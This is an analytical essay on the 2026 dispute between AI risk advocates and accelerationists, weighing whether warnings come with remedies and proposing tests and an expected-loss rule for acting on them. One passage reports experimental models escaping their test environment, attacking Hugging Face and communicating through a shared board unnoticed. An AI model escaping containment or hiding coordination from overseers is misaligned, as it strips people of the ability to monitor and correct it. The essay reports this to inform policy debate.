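# Are AI risk warnings actionable? The dispute between "doomers" and accelerationists over who offers something constructive

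## The two camps and how the dispute arose

The dispute over artificial intelligence (AI) risk is about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and what governments and companies should do while nobody knows for sure. Risk advocates argue that the danger is real and calls for action now. Their opponents call them "doomers", a mostly hostile label. Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible and think restraint does more harm than good. Each camp accuses the other of offering nothing constructive. People had traded that accusation for years, mostly online, before it reached the White House in September 2026.

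Risk advocates most fear losing control of AI. Engineers train a modern AI model on data and then test what it does, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They have no method that guarantees it will pursue only the goals they intended. Specialists call this the alignment problem, and *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes it as unsolved. The consequences are small when the model is weak, but some risk advocates think a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, could cause human extinction, because a system that outthinks its operators may also be able to stop them from switching it off.

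Misuse is a different worry because it can happen even when a model works as intended. A model with enough knowledge of viruses or computer networks to help defend against attacks also has enough to help an attacker. Competition makes both dangers worse. A company that holds a model back for another month of testing expects a rival to overtake it, and countries reason the same way about each other. Governments may also be too slow to step in. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from hardly being able to program to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one of those companies.

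Accelerationists expect AI to speed up medicine and science, make people richer and keep the United States ahead of China. On this view, a year's delay also harms people, including patients who needed a drug a year sooner. *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide to the dispute by the news agency AFP, published by eNCA, describes accelerationists as believers in technology's inevitability and its basic benefit to society who "also make their fortunes on its success". Many risk advocates share these hopes for AI. Amodei, for example, has written at length about what it could do for biology and for poor countries, but he disagrees with accelerationists about how fast it is safe to pursue those benefits.

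### Where the labels came from

The warnings began outside the industry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, has spent two decades arguing that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. Many of his readers gathered on LessWrong, a website he started in 2009, and called themselves rationalists because they wanted to reason better under uncertainty. In the 2010s the same worry spread to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to decide where money and careers do the most good. Its donors paid for much of the early research on AI safety. Opponents still bring up this history, and in 2026 they use "effective altruist" as an insult, much as they use "doomer".

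ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, made AI risk a mainstream political issue. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the computer scientists whose research made such systems possible, began to warn publicly about AI. In March 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and his Future of Life Institute organised an open letter asking laboratories to stop developing the most advanced systems for six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk, but no major laboratory paused.

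Effective accelerationism (e/acc) started on Twitter in 2022 among mostly pseudonymous posters, who rejected effective altruism's caution and adapted its name partly to mock it. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which argued, among other things, that slowing AI down would lead to deaths. This gave the online subculture a rich and well-connected spokesman. AFP now counts Andreessen among several investors with considerable influence in the White House, along with David Sacks, who was Donald Trump's "AI czar" and still advises him.

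### Why two camps are too few

AFP sorts the participants into doomers, accelerationists and a "cautious middle" of large companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which talk about safety while working to keep regulation light. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the US public broadcaster NPR, treats even that division as too simple and describes a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than two sides. The usual labels blur at least four positions that matter to the question of who has something constructive to offer.

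Some risk advocates work inside the laboratories and want to keep building. They favour pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the capabilities of frontier models improve, without stopping entirely. Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given time. The best known of these advocates is Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, which he thought was not taking the dangers seriously enough. Critics call him a hypocrite for selling the technology he warns about.

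Others want a full halt, including Yudkowsky and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, who wants Congress to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, is at the opposite end of American politics, but he also signed a public call in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence. People who want a halt see a laboratory that promises to go somewhat slower as still part of the problem.

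Another group, on the left, also objects to the talk of catastrophe. In response to the 2023 pause letter, former Google researcher Timnit Gebru and several co-authors argued that hypothetical disasters distract from the harm that companies already do with AI to workers and to people whom automated systems misjudge. Scott (2026) makes a similar argument in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* about two letters from the AI industry, which he says seem to contradict each other but point toward the same future.

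There are also technical sceptics. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, has for years dismissed their warnings of existential danger as overblown. Anirudh Dinesh's *The Halitosis of Our Times*, published by Reboot Democracy, is milder and makes little case for faster development. It treats a much-discussed AI break-in of 2026 as a chain of poor human decisions and asks people to treat AI as engineering rather than mythology.

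The labels "doomer" and "accelerationist" fail because they combine two separate questions, how likely a catastrophe is and how much to restrain AI companies. Gebru gives little credence to the catastrophe scenarios but wants much more restraint, while Amodei takes the scenarios seriously and runs a frontier company. Knowing that someone is a "doomer" is therefore not enough to tell whether they would support a ban on the next model or sell it themselves.

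### September 2026

Alarm had been building all year. In January Amodei published a 38-page essay in which, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he warned of civilisation-level damage unless people acted quickly and well. He also wrote there that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. By June his company had partly moved away from that position. Anthropic asked all the laboratories, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their own successors, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In July more than 1,000 laboratory employees endorsed the idea of pacing AI development.

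The danger also became less hypothetical over the summer, when OpenAI disclosed that experimental models had broken out of their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store code and models. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a newsletter post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, the models had been able to access what amounted to a shared message board for months, and OpenAI noticed only after the attack. MacCarthy and Beier point out that all this happened during research and testing, with models no customer had ever used, so rules about public releases would not have covered it.

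On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a series of posts on X. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had spent four months at Anthropic. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, gave him three years "at the lab", a figure that includes his earlier job at OpenAI. On 9 September he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from talking up the company's power. He still held shares in OpenAI.

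Coxon's claims in that interview were narrower than the posts that made him famous. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also found some of his colleagues' fear of OpenAI and of China excessive, and thought it helped them justify pushing on. His testimony is therefore good evidence of what people inside a leading laboratory believe and of the pressure they work under, but not of a particular safety failure at Anthropic, and he did not claim it was. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

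Four days after the resignation, on Saturday 12 September, the heads of rival laboratories endorsed pacing within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. At 10 a.m. Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must pace the frontier. An hour later Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct, with details still to work out. Although Musk had signed the 2023 letter, Berkowitz says that he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Still, no group of competitors this large had said anything similar before, and nobody had yet agreed on how much to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), another Associated Press report, lists competition at home and abroad, the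 profit motive, and the president as obstacles.

The backlash had already begun. Bolt (2026), in *Jensen Huang Calls AI Doom 'Complete Nonsense'*, reports that Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dismissed the fears the day before. Late on the Saturday night, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture" (an attempt by companies to shape rules to their own advantage) or an election-season "psyop", with the congressional elections 51 days away.

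Trump joined in on Monday 14 September with six posts on his network, Truth Social. According to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), an AFP report, he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and described the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world as a hoax wilder than the investigation into his ties with Russia. He accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel" and asked why AI firms would want regulation that would bankrupt them. He added that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reads the posts as a change of tone from a president who had favoured fast development from the start but now took the alarm as an attempt to deny him his place in history. The alarm continued. Share prices fell, the UN's human rights chief asked countries and companies to act urgently, and on 29 September Trump met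 the top executives of AI firms at the White House.

### Who drove the backlash

Much of the counter-attack was aimed at people. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), published by the Foundation for Freedom Online on 21 September, is a fair example. It criticises the nonprofit METR, which tests frontier models, and the proposal for embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who would work inside AI companies with employee-like access. The foundation compares AI safety experts with the fact-checkers and moderators of the social media era, whom it regards as censors. It also brings up METR's collaboration with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that gets more than half its money from the federal government, and the views of METR's chief executive on open borders. These criticisms do not establish whether an outside assessor inside OpenAI would have caught the attack on Hugging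 Face.

The most detailed study of the reaction comes from Tyler Johnston. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published by the online outlet Model Republic, set out to learn whether the criticism was spontaneous or organised. Using keyword searches and AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 posts from Twitter and identified dozens of accounts that were promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. The four he names in his description of the method are:

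- that effective altruism is a "doomer cult"
- that AI safety is a project of the "woke left"
- that METR deserves distrust
- that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary

Each line had been around for a long time and spiked right after Coxon resigned. Johnston attributes much of the volume to an overlapping network of accounts with ties to the White House, Andreessen's investment firm, the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and political groups such as Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. He also found active critics with no known link to the industry, including a few on the left who regard the safety fears as industry hype.

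Johnston searched for attacks and then studied the accounts that made them. His count therefore shows which of those accounts posted most, and when, but not how much of all the scepticism about AI risk comes from people with industry ties. The timing does not prove coordination either, because a thread with 173 million views would provoke a burst of irritated posts even if nobody organised them.

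Johnston also takes a side in the dispute. He founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit advocacy group and AI company watchdog, and OpenAI has subpoenaed him, as Landymore reports. He told that story on *Why OpenAI is trying to silence its critics*, a podcast from Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. Model Republic's website links to the Midas Project's social media accounts. But Johnston grants that many well-funded groups are also trying to publicise AI risk and that they deserve scepticism too. He concludes that the accusation of running a paid campaign fits the accusers just as well as their targets.

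Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* provided stronger evidence in November. Philip Dowdell followed the tracking links inside posts instead of searching for phrases, and found more than 80 influencers on X whom a marketing firm, Urban Legend, had probably paid to share largely pro-industry articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most disclosed no payment. One who did named Build American AI, a political group connected to Andreessen and to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group was paying for pro-industry messages in the same period in which OpenAI's chief executive endorsed pacing, which makes it hard to place OpenAI's leaders in a single camp.

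### Two separate charges

Most of what people said in September 2026 concerned motives. Sacks suspected the laboratories of wanting rules that would crush smaller rivals, and Johnston suspected the laboratories' critics of working for investors. Either suspicion could be right, but that would not show whether a workable proposal exists. There are two charges beneath the talk of motives, and they need different evidence.

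One charge is that those who warn about AI frighten people without offering them anything constructive to do. Hubinger's admission gives this some support, because a company that warns of catastrophe and has no plan is in an awkward position. But a person who does not know how to make a machine safe can still propose building it more slowly or letting outsiders inspect it. Sacks could dare the laboratories to pace themselves only because somebody had already proposed it. Whether the charge is fair depends on what risk advocates have actually proposed and whether it could work.

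The other complaint is that people who dismiss the warnings offer nothing constructive. Accelerationists can answer, correctly, that they build things, but that doesn't explain what they would do if the risk advocates turned out to be right. On 14 September, the president offered himself as the answer to that question. A sceptic like LeCun can make the better reply that nobody has to offer a plan for a danger that does not exist, though this reply is only as strong as the reasons for thinking the danger is not real.

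Both charges could be true, or neither. In his January essay, Amodei came close to endorsing both when he remarked that, oddly, neither accelerationists nor safety advocates had given people anything inspiring to fight for.

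## The charge that risk advocates offer nothing constructive

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies many of the chips behind advanced AI, has been accusing risk advocates all year of offering nothing constructive. He does it in long interviews, while most others who make the charge do it in a post or a passing remark. He makes several complaints, and he concedes more to risk advocates than the headlines about him suggest.

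### What Jensen Huang has said

In January 2026, on the podcast No Priors, Huang said that well-respected people had done a lot of damage by telling stories about the end of the world. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth* quotes him as saying that such stories were "not helpful" to people, the industry, society or governments. Çelebi's (2026) *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams “doomsday” AI narratives* reports that he also thought they were harmful because pessimism puts people off investing in AI safety. On the same podcast, he argued that no company should ask a government for more regulation, because the company's intentions are bound to be conflicted. But he granted that it was "too simplistic" to dismiss either side entirely, according to a Business Insider report that Slashdot quotes.

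In July, Nvidia's CEO urged Washington to listen to more than "one or two" chief executives and not to restrict AI over scenarios that had not happened, which he called science fiction (Axios, *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, 2026). At a G20 meeting in North Carolina in September, he asked officials not to regulate "hypothetical, theoretical harm" and said companies should take it upon themselves to develop AI safely, according to Gizmodo. He also said the worst outcome for a country was to be left behind (The Standard, *Nvidia CEO urges G20 to avoid AI rules on theoretical harms*). Ranking that outcome as the worst makes sense only if a catastrophe is so unlikely that a government can leave it out of the comparison.

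On 14 September, Huang was on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles when Trump phoned him. He put the president on speakerphone, and the two rejected the fear of an AI takeover to applause (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*). Outside the call, Huang was more careful. He praised Jacob Coxon's "great courage" and advised any company that feels it has lost control to slow down or stop for a while (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*). He also said the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*). According to a Chinese account, he took the safety part of Amodei's pacing essay seriously but objected to its predictions (龙, 2026, *黄仁勋发声*).

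A few days later Huang sounded less cautious, telling CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. He also said that the industry should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should", as Hong (2026) reports in *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons*. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, contrasts the CBS interview with his advice to pace, which the headline places in August. But Huang gave that advice at the summit, less than a week before the interview. The two statements are also easier to reconcile than the headline implies, because the zero applied only to 2030. He did not tell CBS who decides when a company is going faster than it should, and at the summit he had left that to the company's own feeling.

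In the CBS interview, he also said that people who build AI and frighten the public about it "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". He suspected that the laboratories wanted relief from existing laws more than they wanted new ones.

Huang's fullest statement came on 23 September, on Ezra Klein's podcast for The New York Times. When Klein raised Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the chance of disaster, Huang answered, "Enough predictions". He said that being an alarmist did not mean a person was doing a social good, and he worried that young people would skip college because they expected AI to take their jobs. Scribner (2026) reports these remarks in *Enough predictions*. Ruberry (2026) points out in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’* that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning the UN about risks to humanity at about the same time.

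Yet Huang also made his largest concessions in this interview. *Don't ship the product* (Dina, 2026) reports that he backed third-party safety auditors, which more than 1,300 laboratory employees had asked for in a letter. He said Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification, while most laboratories put 80% into capability, and he expected the laboratories' balance to flip. He also said that if the laboratories really could not contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down".

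So Huang supports one of the risk advocates' proposals and distrusts others, rather than claiming that they have none. His main complaints are that the predictions frighten people for no good reason and that the laboratories already have the power to act on their own fears. Hong (2026) notes in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* that Nvidia sells more chips when AI development runs at full speed, but adds that a turn towards security against rogue agents would also sell chips.

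### "The only solution they see"

David Shapiro, a YouTuber who once belonged to the AI safety movement, comes closer to the popular form of the charge. He wrote *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence* as daveshap about two years after the pause letter of March 2023. In it he says that "the only solution they see" is to halt all AI progress. He notes that the pause never happened and that nothing bad followed. When he told people in the movement that geopolitics made a pause impossible, he says, they replied that it was the only solution and ganged up on him. He had once written a book proposing his own remedy, an AI with values that would make it more benevolent over time. He now calls the book irrelevant and says he found in his own experiments that it was not hard to give an AI any values he wanted.

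Shapiro's description is based on the people he argued with. It fits Yudkowsky fairly well, but not Amodei, who in January called stopping the technology untenable. On 15 September, while Huang's advice was to "run as fast as you can", Amodei called for three courses of action, starting with independent evaluators inside AI companies, according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). If risk advocates see halting as the only solution, they do have a proposal, and Shapiro's real objection is that nobody could carry it out.

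### Five different complaints

People who say that risk advocates offer nothing constructive can mean any of five things:

1. Risk advocates have no proposals. They describe a danger and leave it there.
2. They have proposals, but these are too vague to act on. "Pace the frontier" names no speed, and the laboratory heads who endorsed it in September had not agreed on one.
3. Nobody could carry the proposals out. Shapiro says this of a pause. Even a slowdown among a few American companies runs into competition law, and by late September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI faced an antitrust suit over slowing down together, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down* (2026).
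4. The proposals would do harm. Huang fears that cautious countries will fall behind, and Sacks fears regulatory capture.
5. The warning itself does harm, whatever proposals come with it. Huang's student who gives up on college belongs here.

Each complaint needs its own answer. A single bill refutes the claim that there are no proposals, and a bill with definitions and deadlines also answers the charge of vagueness. Whether anyone could enforce it depends on courts, laboratories and foreign governments. Judging whether it would do harm requires comparing its drawbacks with the size of the danger. The claim that warnings themselves do damage is about psychology, so even a good bill would not answer it.

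An episode from the early railways shows how little it can help to answer only one of these. In the 1820s, before Britain had any locomotive passenger service, one commentator thought even eighteen miles an hour was far too fast and hoped Parliament would limit trains to eight or nine. His proposal was specific, and Parliament could have passed it, but it would have lost most of the benefit of railways.

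Critics of AI risk advocates often switch complaints as the argument goes on. That is fine if they admit it, but some of the complaints are inconsistent with each other. When Trump asks why AI firms would want regulation that would bankrupt them, he assumes that somebody has proposed regulation strong enough to do so. A critic can consistently call pacing too vague and a ban on superintelligence too harmful, because those are different proposals, mostly from different people, but it is harder to defend making both complaints about the same proposal.

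Risk advocates, too, evade criticism by answering every complaint with a list of bills. That works against critics who say no such bills exist, but Shapiro would still ask which of those bills China would follow.

### The argument behind the charge

None of these critics sets the argument out in full. Put together from what they say, it would run roughly like this:

1. A warning is worth making only if it comes with a remedy.
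2. Risk advocates have no remedy that is specific, feasible and beneficial.
3. People who build AI do produce remedies.
4. So building is the constructive stance, and warning is not.

The claim about builders depends on what "remedy" means. A model that helps chemists find a cancer drug is a remedy for cancer, but the argument requires remedies for the danger that the warnings are about, such as a better way to keep an AI agent inside its test environment. Builders do produce some of those, and Nvidia released its own safety software in late September. But some people who work on such safeguards, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, are risk advocates themselves. The conclusion separates those who build from those who warn, but in the laboratories the same people often do both.

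Whether risk advocates have a good remedy and what builders have produced are questions of fact, and answering them requires looking at actual bills and software. The premise that a warning needs a remedy, if true, applies to warnings in general, so it can be tested against cases that have nothing to do with AI.

### Does a warning need a remedy?

The demand that warnings come with remedies has much to recommend it. People can pay attention to only so many dangers, and one that nobody can do anything about gives them little but dread. Having to propose a remedy also exposes some alarms as unfounded, because it requires thinking through how the harm would come about. Between colleagues with roughly equal knowledge and power, "bring me a solution along with the problem" can be a sensible rule.

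The philosopher Raymond Geuss questions the rule in his essay "Must Criticism Be Constructive?", which appeared in his 2014 collection *A World without Why*. He asks who decides what counts as constructive. Often it is the people being criticized, or those who are comfortable with things as they are. When they demand constructive criticism, the critic has to produce a plan that they consider practical. A critic who objects to the whole arrangement cannot do that, however good the objection is. For example, if an AI company's managers take it for granted that they will build the next model, they can regard an outside evaluator as constructive and a ban as unconstructive without considering the merits of either.

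Geuss's point is a reason to distrust the demand when it comes from the person being criticised. It does not show that critics have no obligation to offer anything constructive, and it can be used to defend bad criticism as well as good. It also fits some risk advocates better than others. A philosopher who thinks a society has gone wrong may not need a legislative programme, but someone who wants Congress to act within a year can fairly be expected to say what Congress should do.

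Suppose an airline passenger smells smoke but doesn't know where it is coming from, can't fly the aircraft, and has no idea how to put out an electrical fire behind a panel. She should tell the crew at once, and nobody would reproach her for having no remedy, because the crew know more than she does and early notice makes their job easier. But she should tell them which row she is in and describe the smell, and she should not run down the aisle shouting that everyone is going to die. Huang's complaint about frightening people would apply to the shouting. If she has smelled smoke on her last ten flights, the crew may reasonably give her report less weight.

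The example fits Coxon, who reported what he had seen and then left, much better than it fits Amodei. Amodei is more like a captain who announces that he smells smoke and keeps climbing. Passengers would expect a captain to say what he was going to do about it. That is the fair part of Huang's attack on the laboratories, which he described to Klein as "companies with agency", as quoted by TechSpot.

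The ozone layer is a harder test, because those who warned about it wanted a large industry to change before it had substitutes for everything it sold. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. They calculated that the gases would drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight would split them and release chlorine, and that each chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet observed the damage when Molina and Rowland called that autumn for an end to CFC spray cans.

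CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans because pumps and other propellants already existed, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Replacing them in refrigeration was much harder. CFCs do not burn and are not poisonous, and no manufacturer had a substitute ready that was as safe in a kitchen. The chairman of DuPont, the largest producer, had reportedly called the theory a science fiction tale. The company looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but largely gave up around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, in 1987, and within a few years companies were selling substitutes for refrigeration.

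Molina and Rowland warned about the coolant in refrigerators before anyone had invented a replacement. DuPont had little reason to invent one while nobody was worried about the old coolant, and it stopped looking when the pressure eased. In this case the remedy came because of the warning and the rules that followed it. I would therefore need a very good reason to accept that a warning is worth making only if it comes with a remedy.

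The parallel with AI is limited. CFCs were a small group of chemicals from a few producers, and scientists could check the chemistry in a laboratory. A new coolant also did the same job as the old one, whereas frontier AI has no obvious substitute that would bring the same benefits without the danger. The ozone case shows that a warning can be worth making before a remedy exists, but it is not evidence that a remedy for AI risk will be found.

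Ignaz Semmelweis had the opposite problem. His remedy was specific, cheap and effective, but many leading doctors rejected his explanation of the disease. In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital ran two maternity clinics, one staffed by midwives and the other by doctors and students who also dissected corpses. Childbed fever killed about one mother in ten in the doctors' clinic, roughly three times the rate in the midwives' clinic. Semmelweis concluded that the doctors carried something from the corpses on their hands, and in May 1847 he made them wash in a chlorine solution. The clinic's death rate fell from about 18% in April to about 2% in June. But he couldn't say what the substance was or how so little of it could kill, and his account matched no accepted theory of disease. He also hurt his case by waiting until 1861 to publish a full account and then abusing his opponents in open letters.

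Semmelweis's colleagues wanted to know why they should believe him, and offering a remedy did not answer that question. Much of Huang's criticism is similar. When he says that Hinton's estimate is not grounded in science, he is asking for evidence, which no bill would supply. Semmelweis is an imperfect precedent for risk advocates, though, because he could point to a fall in deaths within weeks, while they warn of something that has never happened and so have no comparable figures.

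### A duty to help find a remedy

These cases do not refute the weaker demand that people who warn of a risk should help look for a remedy if they can. Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress, which promotes technological progress, defends a similar view, which he calls "solutionism". When he applied it to AI in 2023, he saw optimists becoming complacent and pessimists becoming defeatist, and he asked both to admit the risks, search for more of them and work on fixes. He regards safety as one of the achievements of progress, since engineers had to invent the seat belt and researchers had to develop the clinical trial.

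One of Crawford's historical examples is William Crookes, a British chemist who warned in 1898 that the world would run short of wheat as natural nitrate fertiliser ran out. Crookes had no industrial process for making enough fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air, but he said that chemists had to find one. Fritz Haber did so about a decade later.

Crawford addressed his plea mainly to people inclined to dismiss AI risk. He told them that they lose credibility by doing so, and that if nobody offers a worried public a plan under which AI development continues, the public will get some other plan. His advice to the pessimists is more open to dispute, because he wants the purpose of identifying risks to be making technology safer, not slowing it down. Whether slowing down is part of the solution depends on how hard the problem is. If nitrogen fixation had taken fifty years instead of ten, a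 sensible government would have rationed nitrates while the chemists worked. If making a superintelligence safe is very difficult, and humanity might not recover from a single serious mistake, then researchers need time as much as ideas.

Hubinger's case shows the difference between the two duties. He says Anthropic has no plan yet, so he fails the demand for a remedy, but his job is to look for one. People with less expertise can help too. A programmer who doesn't know how to control a superintelligence can still write a tool that lets companies report how much computing power they used to train a model, which would make a later rule on training easier to follow. People who refuse to discuss whether their own proposal could work fail in the duty to help look for a remedy, and if Shapiro's account is accurate, those who ganged up on him failed in this way.

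How much someone who warns of a danger should do about it depends on what they know and control. The passenger has done her part once she has told the crew. A company that warns about its own product should do much more, because it has the engineers, the test results and the ability to shut the product down, and it earns money from the product.

### When "do not do this" is a proposal

"Don't eat those mushrooms" is complete advice even if it offers no alternative, because the listener was about to eat them, knows how to leave them alone, and will be no worse off than before. Telling a company not to train its next model can be a proposal in the same sense, since the company is choosing to train it and knows how to stop.

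Advice not to do something is incomplete when the act was meant to solve a problem that remains. Suppose a surgeon offers a dangerous operation to a patient with a serious illness. A friend who says "don't have it" has to take the illness into account. This is the accelerationists' best reply, because they see AI as the operation, and disease, poverty and Chinese power as the illness. Still, the friend doesn't need to offer another cure, only to show that the operation is more likely to kill the patient than the illness is. A risk advocate who wants to halt AI has to make the same comparison, and saying that halting is simple is not enough.

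Huang cannot object to a halt by arguing that stopping is never constructive, because his own advice, "Don't ship the product," also tells a company to refrain. Like Yudkowsky's "shut the labs down," it doesn't explain how to make an AI system safe. The two disagree about whether the situation is bad enough to justify a halt.

The disagreement with Amodei is about whether a company can usefully stop alone. Huang told Klein that nobody was pushing the laboratories to release untested products. Dina reports that the employees' letter describes intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down on its own. Both claims can be true, because a laboratory can always hold back its own model, which prevents the harm that model would do but does not stop a rival from carrying on. If the danger could come from any of several laboratories, the proposal has to be that none of them go ahead,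 and whoever makes it has to explain how the companies would check on one another, what would happen to one that cheated, and why a laboratory in China would join.

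## What makes a warning actionable

Advice about mushrooms is easy to follow because the listener already knows how not to eat them. A warning aimed at rival laboratories in several countries needs a good deal more in it before anyone can use it. An actionable warning gives some identifiable actor a reason to choose differently and an available option to choose. That comes down to five tests:

1. Hazard: the warning describes what could go wrong, at least roughly.
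2. Actor: it picks out a person or body that could do something about it.
3. Action: that actor is able to take the step proposed.
4. Trigger: some observable sign marks the moment to act. The sign may already have appeared.
5. Effect: there is a reason to think the action would reduce the harm.

The usual tsunami advice passes all five tests. People on a beach who feel a long earthquake should walk uphill, because the wave is unlikely to reach them there.

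Warnings about AI do less well. Jacob Coxon said in September that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", a remark that Marc Hyden quotes in the R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?*. Taken alone, it gives a hazard and a date, but a senator who read it would not know what to do next. The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed, passes more of the tests. The signatories fear that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing because, they say, no company or country wants to slow down alone. But they do not say what sign should trigger the tools' use.

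A warning can pass the tests without being true or precise. A hoax bomb threat passes them and empties a building. The warning that the Sun will one day make the Earth uninhabitable is true but fails them, because nobody alive needs to change their plans. "The brakes feel wrong, don't drive it" is useful despite being vague, while "the chance of extinction is 14.2%" is precise but useless on its own.

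Popularity doesn't make a warning much more actionable either. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. A politician can learn from these polls that a slowdown might win votes, but not which company should delay what.

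### The decision rule

Because a hoax can pass the five tests, an actor also needs some way to decide whether a warning is worth acting on. Let p be the chance of the harm if nobody acts, L the size of the loss, e the share of the risk that the action removes, and C everything the action costs, including any benefits it delays. Without the action, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss falls to p × (1 − e) × L, but the actor has to pay C. So acting is worthwhile if

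p × e × L > C

Suppose a catastrophe would destroy 100 units of value, and an action that uses 2 units would remove 30% of the risk. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the action saves 30 × p units on average, which is more than 2 whenever p is above about 6.7%. Someone who puts p at 10% should act, because the expected saving is 3 units, but someone who puts it at 5% should not, because the expected saving is only 1.5.

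The threshold depends heavily on e. If the action removes only 10% of the risk, p has to exceed 20%. If it removes 2%, the action only breaks even when the catastrophe is certain. If e is zero, the left side is zero whatever p is, so the warning isn't actionable even if everyone is certain to die.

The value of e depends on what everyone else does, and it can even be negative, for instance if a careful company stops and a careless one takes the lead. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, treats the problem as a game in which each party must decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI designs a better AI, which then designs a better one still. In such a game, a pact between the parties can have a much higher e than one party's restraint.

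The rule also helps to sort out who disagrees with whom:

- Yann LeCun and Donald Trump contest p. They think there is little or no danger to avert.
- David Shapiro contests e. He says geopolitics makes a pause impossible, and a pause that never happens removes no risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky contests e as well, but only for milder measures such as pacing, which he thinks would not save anyone.
- David Sacks and Marc Andreessen contest C. Sacks expects rules to entrench the big laboratories, and Andreessen counts the lives that delay would cost. Hyden makes a similar complaint about Bernie Sanders's bill, which he thinks would kill American AI development and let China pull ahead.
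- Hardly anyone contests L, apart from a few accelerationists who would accept machines as humanity's successors.

Jensen Huang disputes both p and C in the same interviews. The two objections are consistent but need different replies. Better evidence of danger would not persuade Shapiro, who would need to see a pause that China had a reason to join.

### Unlimited losses

Some risk advocates would object to L = 100. Extinction would kill everyone alive and also prevent every later generation from existing, so they treat the loss as infinite. But if L is infinite, the rule breaks down, because any action with the slightest chance of helping is worth any finite sacrifice. The rule would recommend both banning AI and speeding it up, since a superintelligence might one day stop an engineered plague that would otherwise kill everybody. It would also oblige governments to fund every scheme with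 one chance in a trillion of working. Pascal's wager, the argument that a tiny chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God, has the same problem if more than one god might exist.

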